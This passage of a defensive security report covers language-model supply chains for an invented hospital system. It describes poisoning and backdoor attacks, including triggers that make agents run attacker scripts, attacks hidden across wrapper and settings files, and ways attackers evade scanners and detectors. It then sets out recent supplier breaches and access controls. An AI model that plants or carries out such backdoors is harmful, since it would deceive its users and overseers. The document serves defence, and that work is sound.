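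The study measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked. In the simplified model above, clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so adding more does little to correct its weight, which may explain this result. The researchers also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples,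 which may cancel out the dilution.

This finding undermines a May 2025 recommendation from the NSA and its partners to add clean data during training to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. Extra clean data might help against scattered false facts, but it looks like a weak defence against a backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated rule for stealing data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training set, because someone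 who can guarantee that one page is included can make it longer.

### False medical facts

An attacker can also do harm without a trigger, by adding false claims to the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and put some of them into The Pile, a widely used training dataset. In the smallest test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation.

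*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study in which poisoned training data increased harmful answers by 4.8% but left scores on standard language benchmarks unchanged. The researchers then checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

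TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion weights would take 40,000 articles costing under $100, but they did not run that attack. The estimate assumes that the amount of poison has to grow with the training data, which was not true of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. It may well be true of misinformation, because a larger collection contains more true claims about vaccines to counteract a false one, whereas a made-up tag appears nowhere else in the data.

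This kind of poisoning is easier for a hospital to find than a backdoor. The false answers appear whenever someone asks about the subject, so a test on that subject can catch them. General benchmarks miss them because their questions cover other subjects.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers train a pre-trained model for several more rounds before release, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does. They did study a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, and found that it weakened only slowly when they continued training the model on clean text alone.

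Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which the attacker could rewrite at any time. They pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer, through three more rounds of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

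They compared two triggers. One was a row of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the targeted company. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries:

| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Punctuation trigger |
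|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A result of 92.7% could mean a success rate as low as 8% per try.

Later training barely changed the strongest backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Normal tests did not reveal it. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, and the poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

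The poison's effect depended heavily on its form. The results in the table come from documents that stated the rule in passing, such as a programmer's note mentioning that a path now starts a particular script. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the largest model's figures fell to 3.2% and zero. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of response but leaves a false belief intact.

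That explanation would also fit *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which clean preference training cut the success rate of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to near zero. The paper, which considers attackers who poison several rounds of training, warns that the backdoor only appears to be removed. A low success rate can also mislead a tester who tries each prompt once, since a backdoor that works on 1% of tries has about a 28% chance of working at least once in 32 tries.

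Making an agent behave harmfully seems to take far more than the 250 poisoned documents used in the gibberish experiment, at least for models of up to four billion weights. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. With 20 times as many poisoned documents, the rate was 0.8%, so results at this level are mostly noise. The success rate rose with model size in every configuration, which is worrying because leading models are far larger, but nobody has published the same experiment on one of them.

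### Attacks spread across a model package

A model usually comes with other files, such as a wrapper script that builds the prompt and tidies up the answer, and a settings file that controls its behaviour. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid an attack across these two files without changing the model's weights or training data.

The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text called the marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. At runtime, the wrapper computes one hash from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own code. If both match the stored hashes, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. An inspector who reads only the settings file sees two hashes, which are normal in such files, and one who reads only the wrapper sees what looks like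 an integrity check. The researchers built the attack for 15 models, including some whose weights are secret.

The attacker needs quite a lot of access. The secret key is in neither file, so somebody has to supply it on the victim's computer, and the attack can alter only what the wrapper handles. In the hypothetical case, the developer or the hosting company could do this, but a stranger who uploaded a model for others to download would find it harder. Scanning the weights would not reveal the attack, but both files are ordinary program text, so a programmer who read them together and asked why a formatting script needs a secret key could find it.

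Compressing a model can also trigger a backdoor. Hosting companies often store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which this rounding is the trigger. The full-size model behaves well, so tests on the developer's copy would miss the backdoor.

### How defenders look for backdoors

Every available defence makes some assumption about the attacker:

| Defence | What it assumes | How an attacker avoids it |
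|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Poisoned data, or the model's reaction to it, looks unusual | Writing ordinary text, or using a trigger that depends on context |
| Influence methods | The defender has a bad output, or trusted examples for comparison | Keeping the backdoor dormant, or poisoning the trusted examples |
| Trigger search | The trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised | Using a topic or style as the trigger |
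| Scanning model internals | The backdoor leaves a trace like those in known cases | Training the model to hide the trace |
| Retraining on clean data | The new data is clean and contradicts the backdoor | Planting a belief that later training never touches |

#### Outliers and influence

The NSA and its partners recommend running anomaly detection on the data before every round of training. This would catch documents ending in random tokens, but probably not the programmers' notes that Hu and colleagues planted. A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document, because if it catches only 90%, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 2,500.

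Outlier detectors can monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers score these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but two standard outlier methods did little better than guessing on a trigger that depended on context.

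An attribution method in the same tests detected the context-dependent trigger almost perfectly. It is related to influence methods, which trace an output back to the training examples that produced it. The basic calculation compares two sets of slopes:

influence of an example ≈ step size × (slopes of the error on that example · slopes of the error on the output)

The dot means multiplying the slopes for each weight and adding up the results. A large positive number means that training on the example pushed the model towards the output. If a nurse at one of the invented hospitals found a chest-pain message wrongly rated "routine", this calculation could rank all 195,000 training messages by their influence on the mistake, and the falsely labelled ones should come near the top. Somebody has to notice a mistake before the method can be used. It also requires the weights and the training data,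 and takes a lot of computation for large models.

#### Trigger search

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), needs no example of bad behaviour. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned examples.
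2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger: the model pays the fragment unusual attention, its output becomes less random, and it abandons its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. On Llama models with eight billion weights, it found 83% of the fixed-output backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner, and 42% for ICLScan, another scanner.

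The scanner's search is easier because learned triggers are imprecise. In one small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. An attacker could train this imprecision away. Microsoft also says that the scanner requires the model's weights and works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs. The researchers planted their test backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about poison introduced during pre-training, which is the main worry with the invented developer's general model.

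*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that aims to give a rough idea of a backdoor's trigger, which may be enough in practice. In one model, the backdoor opened when a request was surrounded by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, though it did not find the lines themselves and never set off the backdoor. A tester would still have known what kind of prompt to investigate.

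#### Scanning model internals

Other methods look for traces of a backdoor in a model's activations or weights. Anthropic built simple detectors from a model's activations as it answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detectors scored above 0.99 on models in which the company had planted backdoors itself. It is unclear whether they would work on a backdoor that someone else had planted by another method.

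*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model with the changes in clean ones. The method initially flagged two of six clean models only because they had trained with smaller steps. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in a run of 50. The safety margin was smaller on other model families, and for one of them the threshold is based on a single clean model. The approach would suit the hypothetical hospitals fairly well, because their developer could fine-tune a few clean models in the same way for comparison.

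Detectors can also check every input while the model is in use, but even a low false-alarm rate then becomes a burden. A detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) caught 92.4% of triggered inputs on an image-search task while flagging 9.93% of clean ones. On another task, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and flagged 2.6% of clean ones. At those rates, a group of hospitals receiving 1,000 clean messages a day would get about 26 to 99 false alarms daily, even if no triggered message ever arrived.

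### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may not completely solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. The model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like a clean model. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature without the private key. With typical security, a tester making a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had almost no chance of finding one. Even someone who saw the backdoor in use could not make a new input that triggers it.

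This result covers testers who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone who could examine the program might spot the signature check. Another result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers, and nobody has proved the same for a modern language model. The attacker picks first-layer numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem from the same broad family that the ML-DSA signature standard relies on.

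Both constructions assume that the attacker trains the model. Someone who can only alter data depends on what the model happens to learn, and the imprecise triggers that Microsoft found suggest that such backdoors are much cruder. In the invented case, the labelling firm could plant only a crude backdoor, while the developer or the cloud trainer could in theory build an exact one. The hospitals therefore gain more from controlling how the training runs, through the approved program and attested hardware, than from further testing of the developer's finished model.

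The 2022 paper also describes a defence applied when the model is used, which makes several slightly and randomly altered copies of each input and combines the model's answers. The alterations break triggers that depend on an exact pattern. The method works if similar inputs should get similar answers, which is true of many measurements but less so of text, where deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning.

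### Telling drift from an attack

According to guidance from the NSA and its partners, a gradual change in a deployed model's performance is more likely to come from data drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

There is a reasonable case for the rule. Patients' language changes slowly, as new drugs arrive and old ones go out of use. An intruder with a stolen password has reason to hurry, because somebody may cancel it within days. The rule is also easy to apply, since it requires only a chart of the model's performance, and it directs the security team to the changes that would do the most damage if an attacker had caused them.

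However, two of the agencies' own examples of drift are sudden. A data source can switch from miles to kilometres overnight, and a merger between two companies can change who uses a system within a day. A sudden change is probably more often caused by an unannounced software update than by an attack.

The rule also misses several kinds of attack. A dormant backdoor causes no change visible on a chart, and the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored normally at every stage. A model that was poisoned before it entered service has no healthy period for comparison. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to activate gradually, which the rule would classify as drift.

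A patient attacker can avoid setting off an alarm by keeping each day's changes small. Suppose the invented hospitals' model rates 80 of 1,000 messages a day as urgent. Chance typically moves the daily count by about nine in either direction, so a sensible alarm might go off at a change of 26, three times the usual variation. An attacker who turns five urgent messages a day into routine ones would almost never set it off. Over 30 days, the attack removes 150 urgent ratings, while the same kind of alarm for a monthly total goes off at a change of 141. The monthly chart would probably catch the attack, but the rule attributes a gradual decline over a month to drift.

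A better way to distinguish tampering from changes in how patients write is to run a fixed set of old messages through the model every week. Changes in how patients write can't affect the answers to these messages. If the answers change, somebody has altered the model, its software or its settings. If they stay the same while current results get worse, the incoming messages have changed, or an attacker is altering them on the way. Neither result rules out a dormant backdoor. Randomness in the model's output can also change a few answers, so the hospitals should turn it off for this test or learn how much variation is normal.

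### A test plan for the hospital model

The hypothetical hospitals have an advantage over a company that trains on web pages because the labelling firm returns only labels. A dishonest labeller therefore can't insert a strange phrase into patients' messages. Smith and Ingram cite research showing that an attacker can create a trigger by changing labels alone, but the trigger then has to be something patients already write, so the hospitals can search their own messages for it.

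| Test | Effort | Hold the launch if | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses relabel the 5,000 test messages | 83 hours at a minute each | The model misses urgent messages on any one subject | Rare triggers |
| Insert 500 suspicious phrases into 200 urgent messages | 14 hours of computing | Any phrase repeatedly turns "urgent" into "routine" | Triggers not on the list |
| Train two models on labels from different labellers | About one extra training run | A phrase affects only one of them | Poison in the general model |
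| Scan the weights before and after fine-tuning | Depends on the model's size | The scanner finds a working trigger | Triggers that depend on context |
| Compare the full-size model with the installed package | 1,000 messages through each | Unexplained differences in ratings | Backdoors present in both |

The nurses have to relabel the test messages because the labelling firm supplied the original labels. They should then report the results by subject, because the average over all 5,000 messages could hide a much worse result on one subject. If the model correctly rates all of 100 urgent chest-pain messages, the hospitals can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such messages.

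For the phrase test, a program lists every phrase of up to three words in the training messages and picks the 500 most strongly linked to a "routine" label in messages that also mention a danger sign. "Green folder" would rank high on that list. Most of the other phrases will be harmless, such as "last year" or "my father had". The program then adds each phrase to 200 messages that nurses consider urgent, which requires 100,000 ratings at half a second each. Some phrases will change a rating for good reason, so a nurse has to read the changed messages before anyone accuses a labeller.

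Training two models is a version of the agencies' advice to combine several distinct models. One model is trained on labels from seven of the 13 labellers and the other on labels from the remaining six, so a backdoor planted by one labeller affects only one model. If a phrase changes one model's ratings but not the other's, the search narrows to about half the labellers. Two labellers working together could defeat this if they were in different groups, so the hospitals should choose the groups at random and keep them secret. Both models start from the same general model, so any poison in it affects both.

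The comparison with the installed package has to use the compressed weights, wrapper and settings file that will be in service. A programmer should also read the wrapper and settings file together. The hospitals should repeat the whole plan whenever the developer retrains the model, including on the nurses' corrections, and run the fixed set of old messages every week.

None of these tests would find a well-hidden trigger in the general model's pre-training data. The hospitals can limit the harm from such a trigger by adding a simple rule that promptly sends a nurse any message mentioning chest pain, trouble breathing or another item on a short list, whatever rating the model gives it. A trigger can't switch off this rule because it runs outside the model. The rule will move some non-urgent messages to the front of the queue, and it won't help a patient who describes a heart attack as "a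 funny feeling in my arm".

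## Limiting what suppliers and their software can reach

Sending every chest-pain message to a nurse limits the harm from a tampered model but does not prevent data theft. The invented hospitals' top-ranked risk is still that an intruder with a supplier's password could read everything that supplier can read. In autumn 2026, an attack of this kind hit Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses, and the damage spread to its customers Uber, Cursor and Notion.

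### The Fireworks AI breach

The AI company Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 6 October 2026, it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a summary of the company's two bulletins, the intruder had reached the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) of some customers' evaluation jobs. Those settings included access keys, long passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another.

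Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data. It then investigated with Unit 42, a team from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported on 9 November that the attackers had taken account and billing information and, from a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

In a second break-in, on 23 October, attackers hit a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful entry to its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Few Fireworks customers would have included that cloud company when mapping their supply chains.

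Fireworks blames a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to language models and reselling it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's security researchers warned on 2 November that some victims had received abnormal charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The group may therefore have wanted computing power more than data, but the same keys can give access to both.

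By mid-November Fireworks had not said how the attackers got its internal credentials. David also points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion, although all three companies trace their losses to Fireworks.

#### Uber

Uber had created a cloud store where its supplier could work on images of drivers' licences. Attackers accessed it on 7 October, so some of the stolen credentials evidently still worked a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. The attackers took names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), Uber said that its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, and that the credentials gave access to no other Uber systems. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security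 Risks* adds that Uber's own cloud security team managed the store under the company's usual procedures.

The supplier told Uber about the breach on 9 October, and Uber cut its connections. On 13 October Uber found that the attackers had read personal information, and it dated its notices 10 November, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

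Press reports of the number of people affected range from under 8,000 to about 150,000. The low figures are partial counts, because US states have their own notification rules and the totals appeared state by state. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) added up the three available on 14 November:

1,873 (Rhode Island) + 2,567 (Massachusetts) + 3,430 (South Carolina) = 7,870

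The first filings, in three states, covered the "nearly 7,900" people reported in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). Uber later gave regulators a total of 149,346, which *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) rounds up. The three states account for only about 5% of that total, so anyone who judged the breach by the first filings would have greatly underestimated it.

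#### Cursor

Cursor makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. It had been sharing records of the agent's sessions with Fireworks through a storage bucket, a kind of online folder. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, describes how the attacker got from there to Cursor's users:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and copied session records from the bucket. Most dated from 2025.
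2. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened some of the online services that Cursor's staff use. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to replace files on the server that delivers add-ons to Cursor's users. The replacements were altered copies of the add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

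According to Cursor's first notice, *Security notice*, the altered add-on sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to open a permanent remote connection. The connection would have failed on most computers because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. But the add-on still installed the attacker's login key and left scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it.

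The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received one. The first notice listed one affected version, 2.1.313, and the November update added 2.1.312. A company that had checked its computers only against the first notice would have had to check again.

All this was possible with a small amount of exposed data. According to Cursor, the breach exposed session records from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode, and keys belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers.

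#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify conversations with its AI assistant, so that customers could see how their staff used it. Notion (2026) published a dated account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks reports that attackers accessed a small set of data, which Notion identifies as artificial test data |
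| 3 November, morning | Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks reports that the attackers may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data, which includes chat transcripts |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts weren't labelled with their author or workspace, but the text of a conversation can still identify people. Notion advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to replace any password they had pasted into a chat.

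Notion disconnected from Fireworks within a day and deleted its data there the day after, but this could not recover what the attackers had already copied. Notion then had to get the affected dataset from Fireworks to find out what had leaked. Before deleting data at a breached supplier, an organisation should save a list of the files and their hashes to check the supplier's account of what leaked.

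The transcripts also show the limits of zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. Fireworks said that its inference service applies ZDR by default and that it had no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked. Notion's transcripts still leaked, probably because they were in a dataset for classification jobs, which ZDR did not cover.

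### Why a valid login looks normal

A cloud store releases a file if the key is genuine and its permissions include that file. It cannot check who is using the key. When a thief uses a supplier's key, the access log shows the supplier's name, the file and the word "allowed", just as it would if the supplier had used it.

Many alarms are triggered by failures, such as repeated wrong passwords or attempts to open forbidden files. A thief with a working key causes no such failures, but the number of files opened, the time and the network used may look unusual. These signs are harder to judge when the key belongs to a machine-learning supplier, because training normally involves reading an entire dataset in one go.

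### Controls on a supplier's access

Suppose the hypothetical hospitals stop sending files to the labelling firm and instead let its staff read the messages in a store the hospitals run. The storage company then no longer holds a copy. Six controls limit what a thief could do with the firm's key.

#### Separate stores

Each supplier gets its own store, which no other supplier can open and which holds only the data needed for the current job. The labelling firm works in batches of 20,000 messages, so its store can hold one batch at a time, and the hospitals can empty it when the labels come back. A thief who breaks into it then gets at most a tenth of the 200,000 messages.

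Uber's separate store kept the attackers out of its other systems. But it held records of almost 150,000 people, and Fireworks may not have needed all of them at once.

#### Short-lived, narrow keys

A key should allow one kind of action on one set of files for a limited time. The labelling firm would need one key to read the messages in the current batch and another to write labels to a separate folder. Cursor's bucket was read-only, which protected the records from tampering but not from theft, since anyone who can read a file can copy it.

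The supplier's program proves its identity to the hospitals' key server, for example by signing a request, and receives a key that expires after an hour. A stolen one-hour key has 30 minutes left on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key. A thief who finds an expired key in a log or settings file cannot use it.

This fails if the intruder controls the machine that requests the keys, because they can keep requesting new ones. The signing key should therefore stay in hardware it can't be copied from, so that the intruder loses access once the supplier shuts them out.

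#### Network limits

The store can refuse every request that doesn't come from the supplier's own network, so a stolen key won't work elsewhere. After the breach, Cursor extended such limits to its service providers "where possible". It isn't always possible, because some suppliers have no fixed network addresses and others share theirs with all their customers.

An intruder already inside the supplier's network passes this check. The attackers who ran their own program on Fireworks' research machines might have passed it if those machines used addresses that customers trusted.

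#### Removing secrets before sharing

Text often contains passwords and keys unrelated to the task. For example, an engineer might paste one into a chat with a coding agent, or a patient might include the password for the hospital's website in a message.

Scanning programs find many of them by format, because several large companies issue keys that begin with a recognisable prefix. For the rest, scanners can measure how random a string looks:

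randomness in bits = −(sum over each different character of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the character's share of the string. A 32-character key with no repeated characters scores 5 bits, while "password" scores 2.75. The scanner would flag the key but miss "password" and most other passwords that people choose.

A single credential that the scanner misses can be enough to give an attacker access, as Cursor found. Organisations should therefore cancel every credential the scanner finds, as well as deleting it from the text, and set the others to expire so that any left in old records no longer work. Cursor's records were mostly from the previous year, and at least some of the credentials in them still worked.

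#### Alerts on volume and destination

A volume alert compares how much a supplier reads with how much it usually reads. Suppose the labelling firm opens about 2,000 messages a day, and the number typically varies by 150. An alert set at three times that variation above the average goes off at 2,450 messages. A thief who copies the whole batch in an hour triggers it almost immediately.

A thief who takes 100 extra messages a day would trigger the alarm on only about 1% of days. Copying 20,000 messages at that rate would take 200 days, but the hospitals empty the store after ten working days, so the thief would get about 1,000. The alarm and the small store work much better together than either does alone.

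A destination alert goes off when data travels to a network that has never received it before. It can catch a slow theft on the first day, but it also goes off whenever the supplier changes its hosting. The supplier should have to announce such changes in advance, so that the hospitals can treat any other new destination as a theft until someone explains it.

#### A tested way to cut a supplier off

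The hospitals need a written list of every key, account and network connection each supplier has, and someone on duty who is allowed to cancel them without a meeting. They should practise doing this and time how long it takes for the supplier's requests to the data store to start failing. In many cloud systems, temporary keys made from a long-lived key keep working until they expire, even if the long-lived key is cancelled. A drill would reveal this delay.

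A drill also shows what stops working. Cursor disrupted some of its own features when it shut systems down as a precaution. The hospitals in the invented example can suspend the labelling firm for a week with little disruption. If they have to cut off the hosting company, nurses can read messages in order of arrival.

Some connections never get onto the list. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) describes how attackers reached Vercel, a web-hosting company, in April 2026. A Vercel employee had connected a work account to Context.ai, an AI productivity tool. The attackers broke into Context.ai, stole the tokens that let it act in users' accounts, and then read some Vercel customers' settings. An organisation can prevent this by requiring an administrator to approve every outside tool that asks for access to staff accounts.

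### Which control would have stopped which part

The public accounts leave out many technical details, so the matches in this table are informed guesses.

| Part of the breach | Control most likely to have stopped it | How it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Uber's licence images | Network limits | The attackers may have worked from inside Fireworks |
| Copying Cursor's session records | Short-lived keys | The attackers may have been able to request new ones |
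| Getting from the records into Cursor's other services | Removing secrets | The scanner may have missed one |
| Replacing the Claude Code add-on | A narrower credential, unable to change the delivery server | The attackers may have found another that could |
| Taking Notion's transcripts | Emptying the store after each job | The theft may have happened during a job |
| Further losses after 24 October | Cutting Fireworks off after its first bulletin | The customer may not have known that the breach affected it |

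The table omits alerts because they shorten a theft but don't prevent it. The decision in the last row is the hardest in practice. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, saying it had no evidence of access to datasets. A customer that left immediately would have looked overcautious for a month. Copying the data back and suspending the connection until the investigation ends is easier than changing suppliers, and the invented hospitals could do this with every supplier except the one that answers live messages.

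### Gateways and malicious packages

Software that a supplier installs has the same access to data as the supplier. A gateway library is a good example. It is a program that lets an application use many language models through one connection, and each request passes through it in full:

1. The application sends the gateway a prompt, with any attached documents.
2. The gateway chooses a model provider.
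3. It adds the access key for that provider and forwards the prompt.
4. It receives the answer and passes it back.

The gateway needs the keys for step 3 and the prompt for every step, so an attacker who controls it gets both. The keys are useful for LLMjacking, and the prompts may contain patient records. (Attackers can also steal prompts later, on their way through resellers and hosts.)

LiteLLM is a gateway of this kind. Early in 2026, attackers published a version of it that stole credentials. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write and grade training data for AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Meta, one of its clients, paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Mercor's clients had reason to worry about its files as well as passwords, because a training-data company's files show what its clients want their models to learn.

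Mercor does much the same job as the labelling firm in the invented case. If that firm had installed the malicious version, the hospitals' access key would have been among the credentials at risk. The theft can happen before anyone uses the program, because a Python package can add a file that runs every time Python starts.

A service that stores customers' keys is exposed in a similar way. In May 2026 Braintrust, which helps companies test AI systems, urged its customers to replace their API keys for model providers after hackers entered one of its cloud accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

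#### Pinned versions

Installation programs usually fetch the newest version of a package by default, so a malicious release can reach thousands of companies within hours. A team can instead pin its packages, which means naming the exact version to install. If it also waits a week before accepting a new release, others have time to discover any malicious code.

A version pin should also include the file's hash, taken from the original publisher, so that the installer rejects any other file. The attacker who targeted Cursor replaced files on the delivery server, while the original source, a public catalogue called Open VSX, was unaffected. A user who requested version 2.1.313 by number could still have received the altered file.

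Pins have to cover indirect dependencies as well. Old security holes stay in place until somebody updates the pins, and a team that creates its pins on the day of an attack locks in the malicious version.

The supplier can prepare for a bad package eventually getting through by running the gateway in an account that holds only the keys it needs, each with a spending limit. Allowing the gateway to connect only to the chosen model providers also makes it harder to send stolen credentials elsewhere.

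### Model files that run code

Model files can also contain hidden code. Many use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and one of those instructions tells Python to call a named function. This is normally used to recreate a table of weights, but a malicious file can name the function that runs system commands and supply a command that copies passwords stored on the machine. The command runs when the file is loaded, before anyone has given the model an input.

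A program can read a safetensors file without running any code from it, because the file contains no instructions. The file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, size and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, stored as plain numbers.

Software that loads pickle files has improved too. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a popular program for building models, has by default rejected pickle instructions outside a short approved list. Older installations and other programs may still accept any instruction.

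A safer format protects the computer that loads the model, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Some models also come with their own Python code, which runs if the user turns on a setting that allows it, whatever format the weights are in. The hypothetical developer should leave that setting off unless a programmer has read the code.

If a model is available only as a pickle file, the developer can load it in isolation:

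1. Start a temporary virtual machine with no network connection, no stored credentials and no patient data.
2. Copy the model file in, load it, and save the weights as safetensors.
3. Copy out only the new file and delete the machine.
4. Hash and sign the new file, and use that version from then on.

Malicious code can still run in step 2, but it has no access to anything worth stealing and no way to send data out. An attacker who can break out of virtual machines could defeat this arrangement, which is a good reason not to run it on a server that also holds the hospitals' messages.

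### Storage that needs no login

These limits on keys don't help if the store can be read without a key. In October 2026, a leak at 302.ai, a service that sells access to many AI models, exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*). The files were in open storage, so apparently nobody had to steal a login to read them.

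A single setting can make cloud storage public. An engineer may make a folder public so that an application can display uploaded pictures, and other parts of the application may later save chats and documents there. If the folder also lets visitors list its contents, a stranger can download everything with a short program. Some services instead rely on long, random file addresses, which are hard to guess, but anyone who finds one in a log or a forwarded email can still open the file.

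Alerts based on failed logins don't help here either, because anyone can open a public file without logging in. The main cloud companies offer a setting that blocks public access across a whole account, even if an engineer makes one folder public. The hospitals should turn it on for their own storage and require their suppliers to do the same. An application that has to display files can create links to them that expire after a few minutes.

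This is also one of the few supplier failures that a customer can test for without special access. A hospital employee can upload a harmless document through the reseller's service, copy its address, and open that address the next day from a home computer without logging in. If the document appears, the hospitals should stop sending messages through the reseller until it has closed the store and checked who else opened the files.

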